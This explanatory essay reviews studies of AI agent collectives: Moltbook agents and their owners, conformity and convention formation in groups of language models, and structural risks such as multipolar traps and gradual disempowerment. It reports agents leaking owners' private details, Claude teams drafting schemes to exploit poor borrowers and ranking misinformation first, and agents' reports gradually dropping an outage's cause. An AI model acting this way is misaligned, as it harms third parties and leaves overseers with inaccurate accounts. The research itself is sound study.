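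Ning Li scored accounts by how irregularly they posted. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, while one that posts three times in an evening and then not again for two days scores much higher. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li interprets as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which he interprets as a sign of human influence. The rest were unclear.

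After the security breach, the site shut down for 44 hours, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. This created an accidental test of whether irregular accounts had attentive people behind them, because accounts with attentive owners should come back first. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, far more than their usual share.

The method remains indirect. An agent may post irregularly because its owner's computer is off, and an owner can dictate posts that go out on schedule. Accounts with irregular timing were no more likely than others to use promotional language, though Ning Li had expected the two signs to go together. The result also depends on the sample. Luo and colleagues applied the same cut-off of 1 and flagged only 20.1% of their agents, but at least half of those agents had posted no more than twice. An agent with two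 posts has only one gap between posts, so its timing can't show any variation.

The famous posts seem the most likely to have involved humans. Ning Li traced six phenomena that spread widely, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four started from accounts with signs of human involvement, one followed suggestions built into the site, and one had mixed origins.

More human involvement makes Moltbook more "us" in one sense, because a post that an owner dictates says exactly what she wanted to say. But the agent did little more than type it, so the post isn't evidence about delegation. The post may not express her values either. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the files that owners write to set an agent's beliefs, tone and topics, some tightly and some loosely. Owners can use these files to invent a character quite unlike themselves. One participant in Project Deal asked for an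 agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck, and it faithfully sobbed throughout negotiations over a bicycle. Anyone who inferred his own state of mind from its posts would have been badly wrong.

### What an agent takes from its owner

Moltbook publicly links many agents to their owners' Twitter accounts, and Luo and colleagues used these links to measure how closely agents' posts resemble their owners' tweets. They compared the posts of 10,659 agents with up to ten recent tweets from each agent's owner. They scored both on 43 features, such as how often they mention cryptocurrency, how positive they sound, and how often they use words associated with care, fairness or loyalty.

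They then calculated a rank correlation for each feature. This number is 1 if the owner who uses the most angry words has the agent that uses the most, the second has the second, and so on, and it is about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Correlations for 37 of the 43 features were too large to put down to chance. When Luo and colleagues shuffled the pairs so that each agent had a random owner, the resemblance weakened. Agents therefore carry something of the particular people behind them, although not very much:

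| Kind of feature | Number of features | Median correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | 6 | 0.101 |
| Style | 18 | 0.077 |
| Affect (feelings expressed) | 12 | 0.064 |
| Values | 7 | 0.043 |

The strongest single correlation, 0.174, was for the share of capital letters. Values, which matter most for the inheritance claim, were the weakest group, at 0.043. If the scores follow bell curves, then in about 51% of pairs of owners, the one who scores higher on a value also has the higher-scoring agent, compared with 50% by chance. For capital letters, the figure is about 56%.

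These figures probably understate how much agents absorb from their owners. Ten tweets and two posts are too small a sample to measure anyone well, and random noise in both pulls the correlation towards zero. People's own style also varies between platforms. Luo and colleagues cite earlier work that puts the correlation for the same person on two platforms at only 0.10 to 0.15. And values can't show up where nobody discusses them. In the 29 pairs where both owner and agent took a clear political position, their politics correlated at 0.676. This group is too small and unusual to prove much, but it suggests that agents may follow their owners' politics quite closely once politics comes up.

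Counting words is also a crude way to find values. The list for care includes "protect", "safety" and "damage", so a post about protecting passwords raises an agent's score for care. An owner who holds a value deeply might never use the words on its list.

The direction of influence isn't certain either. Luo and colleagues write in their introduction that the tweets came before the agents, which would rule out agents influencing their owners. But they describe collecting each owner's latest tweets without excluding tweets posted after the agent started, so some owners may have been tweeting about what their agents were doing.

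How the resemblance arises matters for the first condition, because an owner can check a file of instructions more easily than habits an agent has picked up from months of errands. Luo and colleagues looked at the half of their agents that had no public self-description, which they took as a sign that the owner had done little to configure them. Among these agents, 33 of the 37 correlations held up. Agents that resembled their owners in one respect also tended to resemble them in others. Both results fit the idea that agents pick up their owners' manner through everyday use. But the researchers couldn't see owners' private instruction files, and a single detailed file could produce the same pattern.

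The data cover Moltbook's first week, when its users were mostly interested in cryptocurrency, AI and software. People who connect their agents to a public forum within days of its launch may give them far more freedom than someone who wants help with her taxes would, and may care less about what the agents say.

### Whether agents came to share norms

The inheritance claim's third condition requires that interaction leaves the agents' aims intact, and Moltbook let a very large number of agents interact. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) examined whether agents changed through contact with one another. The researchers turned each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning and tracked how the posts changed over time. The average post soon stopped changing from day to day, but individual posts remained very different from one another. Agents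 didn't adjust to the reactions their posts received or to the agents they dealt with, and no lasting leaders emerged, a pattern the paper calls interaction without influence.

Other studies did find something like shared norms. In *MoltNet* (2026), most communities on the site had recognisable patterns of posting. When posts in a machine-readable format spread into communities with other purposes, agents complained in 21 of the 30 communities that discussed the intrusion, and in 30 of 60 others that discussed these posts without having received any. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) reports that risky instructions were more likely than others to draw replies that appealed to norms.

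These findings are compatible, because an agent can object to a post without anyone changing their behaviour. Agents may also have had a norm against off-topic posts before they joined Moltbook, since language models learn from human forums, where people constantly complain about such posts. To show that the norm emerged on the site, researchers would need to find that agents behaved differently after spending time there. Li and colleagues looked for such a change and found hardly any.

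Their result may reflect the site more than the agents, though. Ning Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post instead of to another comment, and that agents almost never returned a comment on their own posts. This left agents little chance to influence each other. Li and colleagues also assume that no people took part, so some of the steadiness they attribute to the agents could have come from owners who kept prompting their agents the same way.

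*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analyses the largest dataset, more than 4 million posts by about 185,000 active agents. As in human forums, a few participants and posts accounted for much of the activity, and interest in a post faded with time. Unlike in human forums, upvotes grew more slowly than the discussions did. These statistics describe how attention spreads, not what anyone approves of, so a forum can match them whatever its members value.

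### What the owner left unsaid and what the model added

In Project Deal, one participant's agent bought him the exact model of snowboard he already owned. Anthropic was struck by how well the agent had modelled his taste, but the purchase was pointless. The agent didn't know he already had the snowboard because nobody had mentioned it in the ten-minute interview. A longer interview, or a quick question before buying, would probably have prevented this.

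Owners on Moltbook often hadn't told their agents what to keep private. Luo and colleagues used a language model to search for posts that revealed personal details about owners and found such posts from 34.6% of agents. Most concerned the owner's work, but one agent wrote that courts had seized its owner's bank accounts. People who checked a sample of the model's most confident findings judged 12% of them wrong, and nobody knows how many of the details were true. Some owners may have approved of the posts, though that seems unlikely in many cases because almost half were negative about the owner or mocked them.

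Agents that resembled their owners more closely were slightly more likely to reveal such things. Each standard deviation of resemblance added about 1.3 percentage points to the risk. An agent has to know a lot about its owner to represent her well, which also gives it more to reveal. Meeting the first condition therefore requires discretion as well as knowledge, and a record of someone's preferences may not show with whom she would share private information.

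Other failures did not come from the user. While arranging the day with the dog, one agent apologised for a slow reply and said it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was imitating a person chatting online. Another participant told her agent to buy itself a present for under $5. The agent did exactly what she asked, but the choice of present came from the model. It offered $3 for the ping-pong balls, saying it liked the idea of "19 perfectly spherical orbs of possibility."

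The language model's influence was more systematic on Moltbook. On a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), the agents' average sentiment was 0.447 and their owners' was 0.129. The agents used about a third as many angry words as their owners. Luo and colleagues point to language models' known tendency to sound positive, but the agents' posts were much longer than tweets, which may have affected the scores.

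A rank correlation can't detect this kind of shift. If every agent were calmer than its owner by the same amount, the angriest owner would still have the angriest agent, and the correlation would be a perfect 1. A simple model shows why the shift matters more for a collective than for any single user. Let u be how strongly an owner has some trait, and a how strongly her agent shows it:

a = c + bu + e

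Here b is how much of the trait passes from owner to agent, c is what the base model adds to every agent, and e is an error peculiar to this one. Averaging over everyone gives

average a = c + b × (average u) + average e

Separate errors, such as the second snowboard, tend to cancel out in a large group, so the average of e approaches zero. But adding agents does not change c, and the company that trains the model can change it for all of them at once. If b is also small, the collective mostly reflects the model, as Low and colleagues feared would happen with Habermolt's agents.

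*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market, released by Microsoft, in which assistants act for customers and other agents act for businesses. The best models came close to the greatest possible benefit for everyone, but only when the search for suitable businesses worked ideally, and results got much worse as the market grew. Every model tested strongly favoured the first proposal it received, which gave speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

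Hardly any customer would tell an agent to prefer the fastest seller to the best one. But if all their agents do this, the mistakes don't cancel out, and businesses learn to answer quickly instead of making a better offer. A customer who notices could switch to another agent, but every model in this simulation had the same bias.

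## Groups of aligned models that departed from their members

Agents on Moltbook rarely answered one another's comments, so they had little chance to influence each other. Three laboratory experiments from 2026 made influence unavoidable, and in each, groups of AI models settled on things that single copies of the same model tended to avoid. These results bear on the third condition of the inheritance claim, that interaction leaves the agents' aims intact.

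All three papers call what they found misalignment or a loss of alignment. Only one measures it against a standard written by people, the rules that the models' developer published, while the other two measure it against the models' own leanings.

### How a majority can hold a group in place

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave each of 50 copies of one language model an opinion, such as "renewable energy" or "fossil fuels". They then repeatedly picked a copy at random, showed it the other 49 copies' opinions in shuffled order, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The copies saw no arguments, had no memory of earlier rounds and could not see their own last answer. The study covered nine models, including versions of Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5, and 100 pairs of opinions. Most pairs were political,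 but a few were harmless, such as pizza and pasta.

Two forces explained the answers well. Agents tended to follow the majority, and each model also had a leaning of its own on each question. Let m be the share of agents supporting opinion A minus the share supporting B, so that m is 0 when the group is evenly split and −1 when everyone supports B. The chance that an agent picks A is then

P(m) = ½ {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

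where tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h is their leaning, positive if they lean towards A. Physicists use the same equation for magnets, in which each atom tends to point the same way as the others and also responds to an outside field.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. An agent that sees an even split picks A 60% of the time, so a group that starts evenly split will usually end up supporting A. But an agent that sees 48 out of 50 supporting B picks A only about 4% of the time. About two agents in 50 will then support A at any moment, so the group keeps supporting B even though every member leans toward A. A long run of unlikely choices could still move the group to A, but De Marzo and colleagues found that such states last for a very long time.

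A strong enough leaning prevents this. A group can only stay at a value of m that its members' answers reproduce, so that

m = tanh[β(m + h)]

This equation has a stable solution on the opposite side from the agents' leaning only if β is greater than 1 and

|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, the limit is about 0.27. If h were 0.3 instead of 0.1, even a group that began with nearly everyone supporting B would drift back to A.

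Google's Gemma 3 27B behaved in both ways, depending on the opinion pair. On "gender self-identification" against "biological sex classification", groups that started evenly split always came to support self-identification. When 70% of agents started on the other side, the runs were divided, and when 90% did, virtually all ended with biological sex classification. Groups came to support renewable energy from every starting point. More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell within the range where Gemma groups could get stuck, compared with about 60% for the Gemini model and 30% for GPT-5 mini. To check the formula, the researchers started groups of every model with 95% of agents on the side opposite their leaning. The formula correctly separated the pairs on which groups stayed there from those on which they recovered.

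A group can also be pushed into such a state. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion, to 50 ordinary ones debating the gender question. The ordinary agents switched sides and did not switch back when the stubborn ones left. In some cases, stubborn agents making up less than 10% of the group were enough. On the energy question, 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. By the study's equations, tipping the 50 agents in the worked example from A to B would take 15 stubborn ones. Since an agent reacts only to the opinions it sees, a few accounts that post constantly might have as much influence as many that post less often.

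It is less clear that the groups acted against anyone's values. Many of the questions have no agreed answer, and a group that ends up supporting pasta, for example, has not violated any value. The study also inferred each model's leaning from answers it gave while it could see other agents' opinions, rather than by asking it alone. Even answers a model gives alone may not be a reliable baseline. *MAEBE*, a framework for testing groups of models, found that single models' moral preferences shifted significantly with the framing of the question.

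The agents in De Marzo and colleagues' study also had very little information beyond the list of opinions, and the researchers disabled or minimized the models' step-by-step reasoning. Rewording the instructions did not change the curve's shape, but it could move a particular pair into or out of the range where groups get stuck. The curve fits well, but other formal models of opinion might fit too. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) notes that researchers had not compared such rival models across different language models under the same conditions.

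Still, better models may not solve the problem. In the three model families that allowed a size comparison, the larger model usually followed the majority more strongly. Larger groups also tended to have weaker leanings, which would make them easier to trap.

### When the number of agents changes the choice

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied agents that never see the whole group. In their naming game, two agents drawn at random each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last five encounters. Even so, the whole population nearly always ends up using the same word.

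Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had already found that groups of models form such conventions, and that a group can reliably favour one word even when its members start out neutral. Critics argued that nobody can tell such results apart from data leakage, in which a model repeats something from its training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) disputed this. The inheritance claim faces much the same difficulty in both cases, because users would not have chosen the convention whether it emerged in the group or came from the training data.

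Flint and colleagues studied larger populations of agents. Each encounter has four possible outcomes, so an agent that remembers up to five encounters can be in only 1,365 states of memory. The researchers recorded how likely each model was to pick each word in each state. They could then simulate populations of up to a million agents, according to Quadir, who described the work for City St George's, University of London. They did this for four models and 11 word pairs, most of them socially loaded.

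Interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that the agents already had, and sometimes created or reversed one. Copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups of three settled on "African" in 60% of runs, groups of ten in 72%, groups of a hundred in 98%, and groups of a thousand in all runs. Single copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

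The direction also depended on the model. All four models started with nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", yet populations of Qwen and Phi settled on "her" while populations of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his". The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000. For two of the word pairs, large Llama populations often failed to agree.

Luck matters most in small groups. If the first few pairs of agents happen to match on one word, that word soon fills every agent's memory. In a large group, these early matches cancel out, and the outcome depends on how the model responds to a memory containing both words. That response may differ from the choice it makes with an empty memory, so a group can settle on a word that its members were initially less likely to choose.

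Flint and colleagues caution that the bias they measured is a mismatch with the agents' own preferences in a coordination task, not a departure from human values. An agent that gives up its first choice to match its partner is playing such a game well. To reduce the risk of triggering safety training, the researchers asked each model to predict what "Player 1" would choose, and a model might choose differently when acting for someone.

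Personal agents would also need conventions, such as who pays when a booking falls through, and these could easily favour landlords over tenants. If these results carried over to personal agents, which side a convention favoured might depend on how many agents took part and which model they ran on, and no single user decides either.

### Teams that served the client better

Shen and colleagues gave their agents work to do, unlike the two experiments above. They compared teams of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 with a single copy of the model on 12 tasks. In ten of the tasks, the team was a consultancy whose agents had different jobs and emailed one another to produce a proposal for a client. The researchers based each of these tasks on a case in which a US federal agency took action against a company. In the other two, a team of programmers had to recommend news articles or decide which hospital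 patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The researchers gave false articles more views on average and made treatment eight times as expensive as sending a patient home, so doing well on the business goal meant doing worse on the ethical one.

One client was a bank that wanted to make more money from loans. It pointed out that its most profitable customers were often poorer households and members of certain minorities, who kept refinancing and paying late fees. The single agent refused to target them and suggested helping customers manage their money instead. Shen and colleagues report that its proposal scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, on scales from 0 to 1, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. One team suggested looking for customers in postcodes with low household incomes and sending them automatic refinancing offers. It also suggested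 paperwork to defend the scheme to regulators.

On average across the tasks, teams did better than single agents on the business goal and worse on ethics. AI models marked the consultancy tasks, using rules adapted from the published "constitution" that Anthropic uses to train Claude. Single agents refused more often, and refusals get nearly full marks for ethics, but leaving refusals out reduced the gap by only about a fifth, from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a seven-point scale. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing who had written them also rated the single agents higher on ethics, by 0.72 to 0.38. This is good evidence that the gap is not just a quirk of the AI markers, although only one person rated each proposal.

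For the inheritance claim, the most interesting result may be that the bank got more of what it asked for from the team than from the single agent. In the sense of serving its user, the team was arguably better aligned, but it lost the limits Anthropic had placed on how Claude may treat everyone else. In Krier's scheme, where an agent answers to the law and its provider before its user, teams like this would weaken the provider's layer and leave the user's intact. That would suit a user who wanted to exploit poor borrowers, but the borrowers had no agent of their own in the consultancy.

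The result doesn't hold for every model. Claude Sonnet 4 showed similarly large gaps, but GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a team, and GPT-5 mini often failed to format its emails properly. The paper's earlier title was *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*. The revised title replaces "are" with "can be", which fits the evidence better.

### What gets lost between roles

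A single agent working for the bank sees the whole request. In a team, a manager divides the request into jobs, and the other agents may not see anything left out of their job descriptions. Shen and colleagues found that agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those assigned narrow tasks, such as financial projections or web searches, did the work without mentioning any. Some of these agents then ignored emails from the colleagues who had objected and stopped including them in later emails. An agent could therefore keep its ethical concerns and still have no effect on the final proposal.

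The news task provides an almost comically clear example. One agent documented the system and wrote that it should minimise the spread of misinformation. Another wrote the code that ranked the articles, using the formula

priority = 0.7 × (misinformation score) + 0.3 × (confidence)

and put the highest priority first. This did the reverse of what the document promised. Of the team's top 50 articles, 88% were misinformation, compared with 20% for the single agent. It looks more like a bug than a decision to sacrifice truth for views, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that failures of ability can cause failures of alignment. Readers of the news site would get the same articles either way.

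Krishnan's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, on the blog Strange Loop Canon, describes a simulated service firm whose records gradually lost the cause of an outage at an important customer, Clearwater Medical. Five agents ran the firm, in charge of operations, finance, customer success, engineering and risk. Part of the cause was a decision to hold an approval. The finance agent wrote that the problem concerned "release timing" and didn't mention that decision. The engineering agent read this and described a sequence of releases, which made the decision even harder to recover. The operations agent read that description and changed the job's status to monitoring, with a note about a handoff. By the sixth round, the company's records contained no trace of the cause.

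The decisive evidence had reached all five agents in round five, but they wrote five more reports and changed nothing. The billing system still showed that the clock measuring the outage had stopped, although the outage had lasted long enough to entitle the customer to a credit and trigger a review. Each agent described the part of the problem that belonged to its job, and the next one started from that description, so no agent had to tell an outright lie.

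Simple arithmetic shows how quickly this can add up. If every role passes on a particular fact 80% of the time, the chance that it survives four handovers is

0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

This assumes the losses are random, but in Krishnan's company they were worse, because each role tended to remove whatever lay outside its responsibilities, including the decision that explained the failure. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Chawla, Dziri and colleagues tested similar chains, in which each agent sees only what its predecessors produced. Across these and other settings, they found conformity, deference to authority and failures to keep to assigned roles.

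Krishnan's simulation is more an illustration than a measurement. He doesn't name the model or say how many runs he did, and he tried several scenarios before finding one where the agents' account drifted. The agents stayed cautious when the test looked like an invitation to cover something up, and they reported serious evidence when it was visible from the start. He also ran a single agent through the same events, and its account didn't drift, which supports his view that the division into roles caused the drift.

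Teams of this kind could affect even someone who thinks she has only one agent. Tomašev and colleagues describe a network in which an agent hands parts of its work to cheaper specialists. The mother of the child with asthma might tell her agent to keep diesel trucks away, and that agent might ask a second to handle street access and a third to agree on a price. If the third agent is told only to get a good price, it may sell access to a diesel truck. Her instruction would have been lost among her own agents, before they dealt with anyone else's.

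### Why agents on one base model may err together

Separate users' agents can make the same mistake without communicating. Suppose a thousand buyers' agents read contracts, and each has a one in ten chance of misreading a deceptive cancellation clause. If their errors are independent, any given clause harms about a hundred buyers. If the agents are identical, they all misread about one clause in ten and none of them misreads the others. The average number of mistakes is the same, but a seller who finds a clause that fools every agent can put it in every contract.

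The general formula for the average error of n agents is

variance of the average = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

where σ² is the variance of one agent's error and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' errors. As n grows, the second term disappears but ρ remains. With ρ = 0.2, the average of a million agents is no more reliable than the average of five independent ones. Crowds are often good at guessing the number of gumballs in a jar because people's errors differ, and a crowd of agents has this advantage only to the extent that theirs differ too.

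Researchers disagree about how similar language models are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that their answers to open-ended requests are strikingly alike. In its best-known example, models were asked to write a metaphor involving time, and their answers supposedly fell into just two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, analyzed the same example in several ways and did not find two clusters. They also object to using answers to unrelated requests as the baseline, because two metaphors about time will naturally resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe. Some similarity remained when they used a stricter comparison, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

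De Marzo and colleagues found more direct evidence in models' opinions. Across all the questions, most pairs of their nine models tended to lean the same way, especially pairs from the same family. They attribute this to overlapping training data and similar alignment methods. Users who choose different providers may therefore get less variety than they expect. But the models in the naming game often chose different words, so their similarity depends on the task.

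Instructions from different users could also make agents less alike. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased the variety of models' answers. This is encouraging for personal agents, whose prompts would contain a lot about their users. But varied wording is easier to produce than independent judgement. For example, a thousand agents could each describe a contract in a different style and all miss the same clause.

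### What different users would change

None of the agents in the three experiments had a user of its own. In De Marzo and colleagues' study and the naming game, they had no users at all, and the consultants and programmers shared one task. The agents in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) see only their four nearest neighbours on a grid, which is a more realistic model of a society, but they too are identical. We therefore can't assume the results hold for agents that start with different aims.

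Suppose each agent has its own leaning, hᵢ, set by its user's instructions. In the equation for conformity, the majority's pull, m, always stays between −1 and 1. This suggests that an agent whose leaning is greater than 1 will pick its user's option more often than not, even if every other agent supports the other one. Telling an agent to support the park may well give it a leaning that strong, although these experiments didn't measure it.

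But most users will say nothing about most questions, leaving their agents with only the base model's leaning, which may be as weak as 0.1, and whatever the majority is doing. Agents with firm instructions would then act as the stubborn agents. In the worked example, 15 users who had insisted on option B could lead the agents of 50 users who had never mentioned the matter to support B, and those agents would continue to do so after the 15 had left. Letting those who care most decide might be reasonable, but a count of agents would show 65 users in favour when 50 of them had expressed no opinion.

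The opinions of Habermolt's agents might likewise reflect the base model to begin with and then reflect each other.

Agents with opposed interests could do better. In Shen and colleagues' teams, no agent represented the people a proposal might harm, so objections to it had no advocate. A borrower's personal agent would have the job of finding loan terms that could hurt her. Evans and colleagues rely on the same idea when they compare societies of agents to courtrooms. However, her agent would probably see the loan only after the bank had designed it, and it might give way too easily. Shen and colleagues found that agents trained to be helpful tended to accommodate other agents' requests, adding a warning to an unethical strategy that a single agent would have rejected.

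### Remedies that researchers have tried

The most successful remedy so far was a newer model. Shen and colleagues repeated their tests with Claude Opus 4.5, and the difference in ethics scores between single agents and teams changed as follows:

| Tasks | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

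For consultancy and sepsis, the teams improved far more than the single agents, so how copies of the model work together seems to have improved in the newer version. For news, single agents and teams became more careful by the same amount, so the gap between them didn't change. Despite the better average in consultancy, teams of Opus 4.5 still occasionally produced very unethical proposals in two of the tasks, one about a car factory and one about influencing an election.

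Reorganising the teams helped much less. The researchers tried 90 consultancies of three to 16 agents, some with a strict hierarchy and others with none, and the structure made little difference to the ethics scores. Changing some agents' instructions had more effect, and the proposals got worse as the researchers told a larger share of the agents to ignore ethics.

In the software teams, every piece of code needed a colleague's approval, but reviewers mostly ran the existing tests and approved the work. In one case, an agent that had written a fairly balanced ranking method approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation without pointing out the conflict. Shen and colleagues say in their introduction that simple forms of review did not close the gap, but they report no figures for this. Adding a supervisor may not be enough either, because in *MAEBE*'s tests peer pressure still made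 groups of models converge when a supervisor was guiding them.

De Marzo and colleagues did not test a remedy for conformity, but their equation suggests that agents should answer before they see the others' opinions, as in a secret ballot. Bajaj and colleagues did something similar by having their four credit assessors decide separately, which removed the effect of speaking order. This would remove the pull of the majority, but agents that shared a base model would still share its leaning, and a secret ballot would count that leaning once for every user who had given no instructions.

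Krishnan suggests appointing one agent to keep track of the whole situation, because his single agent kept a consistent account. He hasn't tested this in a team, but one of his failed scenarios offers some support. When all five roles could read the same lasting memo, they behaved like a group editing one document, and the scenario became too simple to test for drift. He counted this as a flaw in the experiment, but a real company might want that result. Agents for different users could not share a memo so easily, because one that preserved every user's reasons would also reveal to the factory how little the poor resident would accept in exchange for her clean air.

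## An economy of faithful agents under competition

The laboratory groups went wrong partly because agents gave in to one another. Even if no agent ever gave in and each did exactly what its user would approve of, the users could still end up with a result they would all have wanted to avoid.

Take two insurance companies whose agents settle claims. At both companies, staff review each decision before it goes out. This catches mistakes, but it costs money and keeps customers waiting. A company that drops review while its rival keeps it can offer a quicker, cheaper service and win the rival's customers. If both drop it, neither wins customers from the other, and both have more mistakes to pay for. Each owner asks her own agent what to do, and what she gets depends on both companies:

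| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps review | 3 | 1 |
| She drops review | 4 | 2 |

Dropping review raises her payoff from 3 to 4 if the rival keeps it, and from 1 to 2 if the rival drops it. Her agent therefore advises her to drop it, and the rival's agent, which serves its own user equally well, gives the same advice. Each owner gets 2, although both would have got 3 by keeping review. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Foreseeing the outcome doesn't help, because dropping review gives her the higher payoff whatever the other owner does.

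Both agents are faithful and equally able, and neither has changed the other's aims. For the two owners, the first three conditions of the inheritance claim hold, but the fourth fails. Under competition, their choices combine to produce a result that violates the Pareto condition, since both owners prefer 3 to 2. Customers who wanted a person to check their claims also lose.

### An older name for the trap

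Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, called such situations multipolar traps. When people compete for one thing, someone finds that sacrificing another value brings an advantage, and the rest must do the same or fall behind. Once everyone has sacrificed the value, the advantage disappears. Spare resources, physical limits and coordination limit these traps, but Alexander expected technology to weaken all three. He took the name Moloch from a poem by Allen Ginsberg. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?*, he explains that picturing the system as an agent helps people notice how unlike an agent it is.

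*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and that niceness can win if they are only 95% selfish. In the insurers example, whether that is enough depends on how much an owner gains by dropping review while her rival keeps it. Suppose each owner counts her rival's gains at 5% of her own. If the rival keeps review, keeping it is worth 3 + 0.05 × 3 = 3.15 to her and dropping it is worth 4 + 0.05 × 1 = 4.05, so she still drops it. She would have to care about her rival more than half as much as about herself to prefer keeping review. But if dropping review alone brought her only 3.05 instead of 4, 5% would be enough, provided she expected her rival to keep review.

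Competition also affects who stays in business. An owner who keeps review on principle earns 1 while her rival earns 4. If this goes on, she may have to sell the company, perhaps to someone who doesn't share the principle. Her values would be unchanged, but they would no longer influence how the company treats its customers.

### A model of competitive layoffs

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, work out a version of this race in which companies replace staff with AI. Workers are also customers, so each layoff reduces what people can spend. In the basic model, automation changes a firm's profit by

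L(s·aᵢ − ℓ·ā − ½k·aᵢ²)

Each firm has L jobs. Firm i automates a share aᵢ of them, and ā is the average share across all firms. For each job a firm automates, it saves s and the industry loses ℓ in sales. The parameter k measures how quickly further automation gets harder.

A firm keeps all the savings from its own layoffs, but if N firms share the market, it bears only 1/N of the sales those layoffs lose. It therefore does best to automate a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its jobs, whatever the others do. Together, the firms would earn the most if each automated a share (s − ℓ)/k, which is smaller whenever there is more than one firm.

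Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate the gap with a case in which AI costs 30% of a worker's wage, laid-off workers recover 30% of their lost income, and workers spend half their income on the industry's product. Then s is 0.7 of the wage and ℓ is 0.35 of it. If k equals the wage, the results are:

| Number of firms | Share of jobs automated | Gain in profit, as a share of the original wage bill |
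|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 66.5% | 1.2% |
| Very many | 70% | 0% |

When there are very many firms, the owners gain nothing from automating 70% of their jobs, while workers lose almost half their income. Yet an agent that advised its owner to automate less would cost her money. More competition makes the result worse, and a monopolist avoids it only because it has no competitors.

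In the model, a universal basic income would help people live but would not change any firm's incentive to automate. A voluntary pact would collapse because each firm gains by breaking it. The remedy that works is a tax on each automated job, equal to the sales other firms lose when that job is lost. In this example, with very many firms, the tax would be 35% of the wage.

These are deductions that depend heavily on some of their assumptions. For example, if laid-off workers quickly found equally well-paid work, ℓ would be zero and the trap would disappear. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas mention that the company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026 and its chief executive expected most companies to reach the same conclusion within a year. This is evidence that firms are automating, but not that they would earn more by holding back together.

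### How institutions could stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the worry from customers to everything else that people contribute to society. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well, partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting, and partly because these systems have needed people in order to function. They think this need may have mattered more than deliberate steering, and that it's easy to overlook because it has always been there.

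In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Someone can buy a coffee because an employer needs her work and pays her for it. States have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom could refuse to cooperate. Governments that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Even harmful ideologies could spread only through living followers, which limited the damage they could do.

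The argument continues that AI removes the need for people. If it does most work better and more cheaply, companies that insist on human oversight will fall behind, as an insurer that kept human review would. States face similar pressure from rival states. People then have less to withhold, so companies and states are under less pressure to serve them. Nobody has to plan this, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that it can happen even while each AI system follows its goals as specified.

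Trouble in one system can then spread to the others. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. Attempts to fix one system can also cause trouble in another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, for example, people can eat, but they depend on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end with people unable to command resources or influence events, and possibly with their extinction. They support the separate steps with history and economics but have no measurements of the whole process.

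A sceptic in LessWrong's discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* asks how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why no politician would win votes by promising to feed people instead of serving AI. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer the first question by citing the English landed aristocracy, who were rich when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. People who own the old economy may likewise lose power when a new one grows much faster.

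The question about politicians is harder for Kulveit and colleagues. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the feedback in their scenario only makes things worse. People act on what they expect, as when customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and bring it down. If they expect AI to take away their influence, they may organise against it well before it does. That seems right, although Jedlička calls his historical analogies mainly heuristic and doesn't forecast who would win. Timing would matter a great deal, because Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-run security forces to make later protest much less effective.

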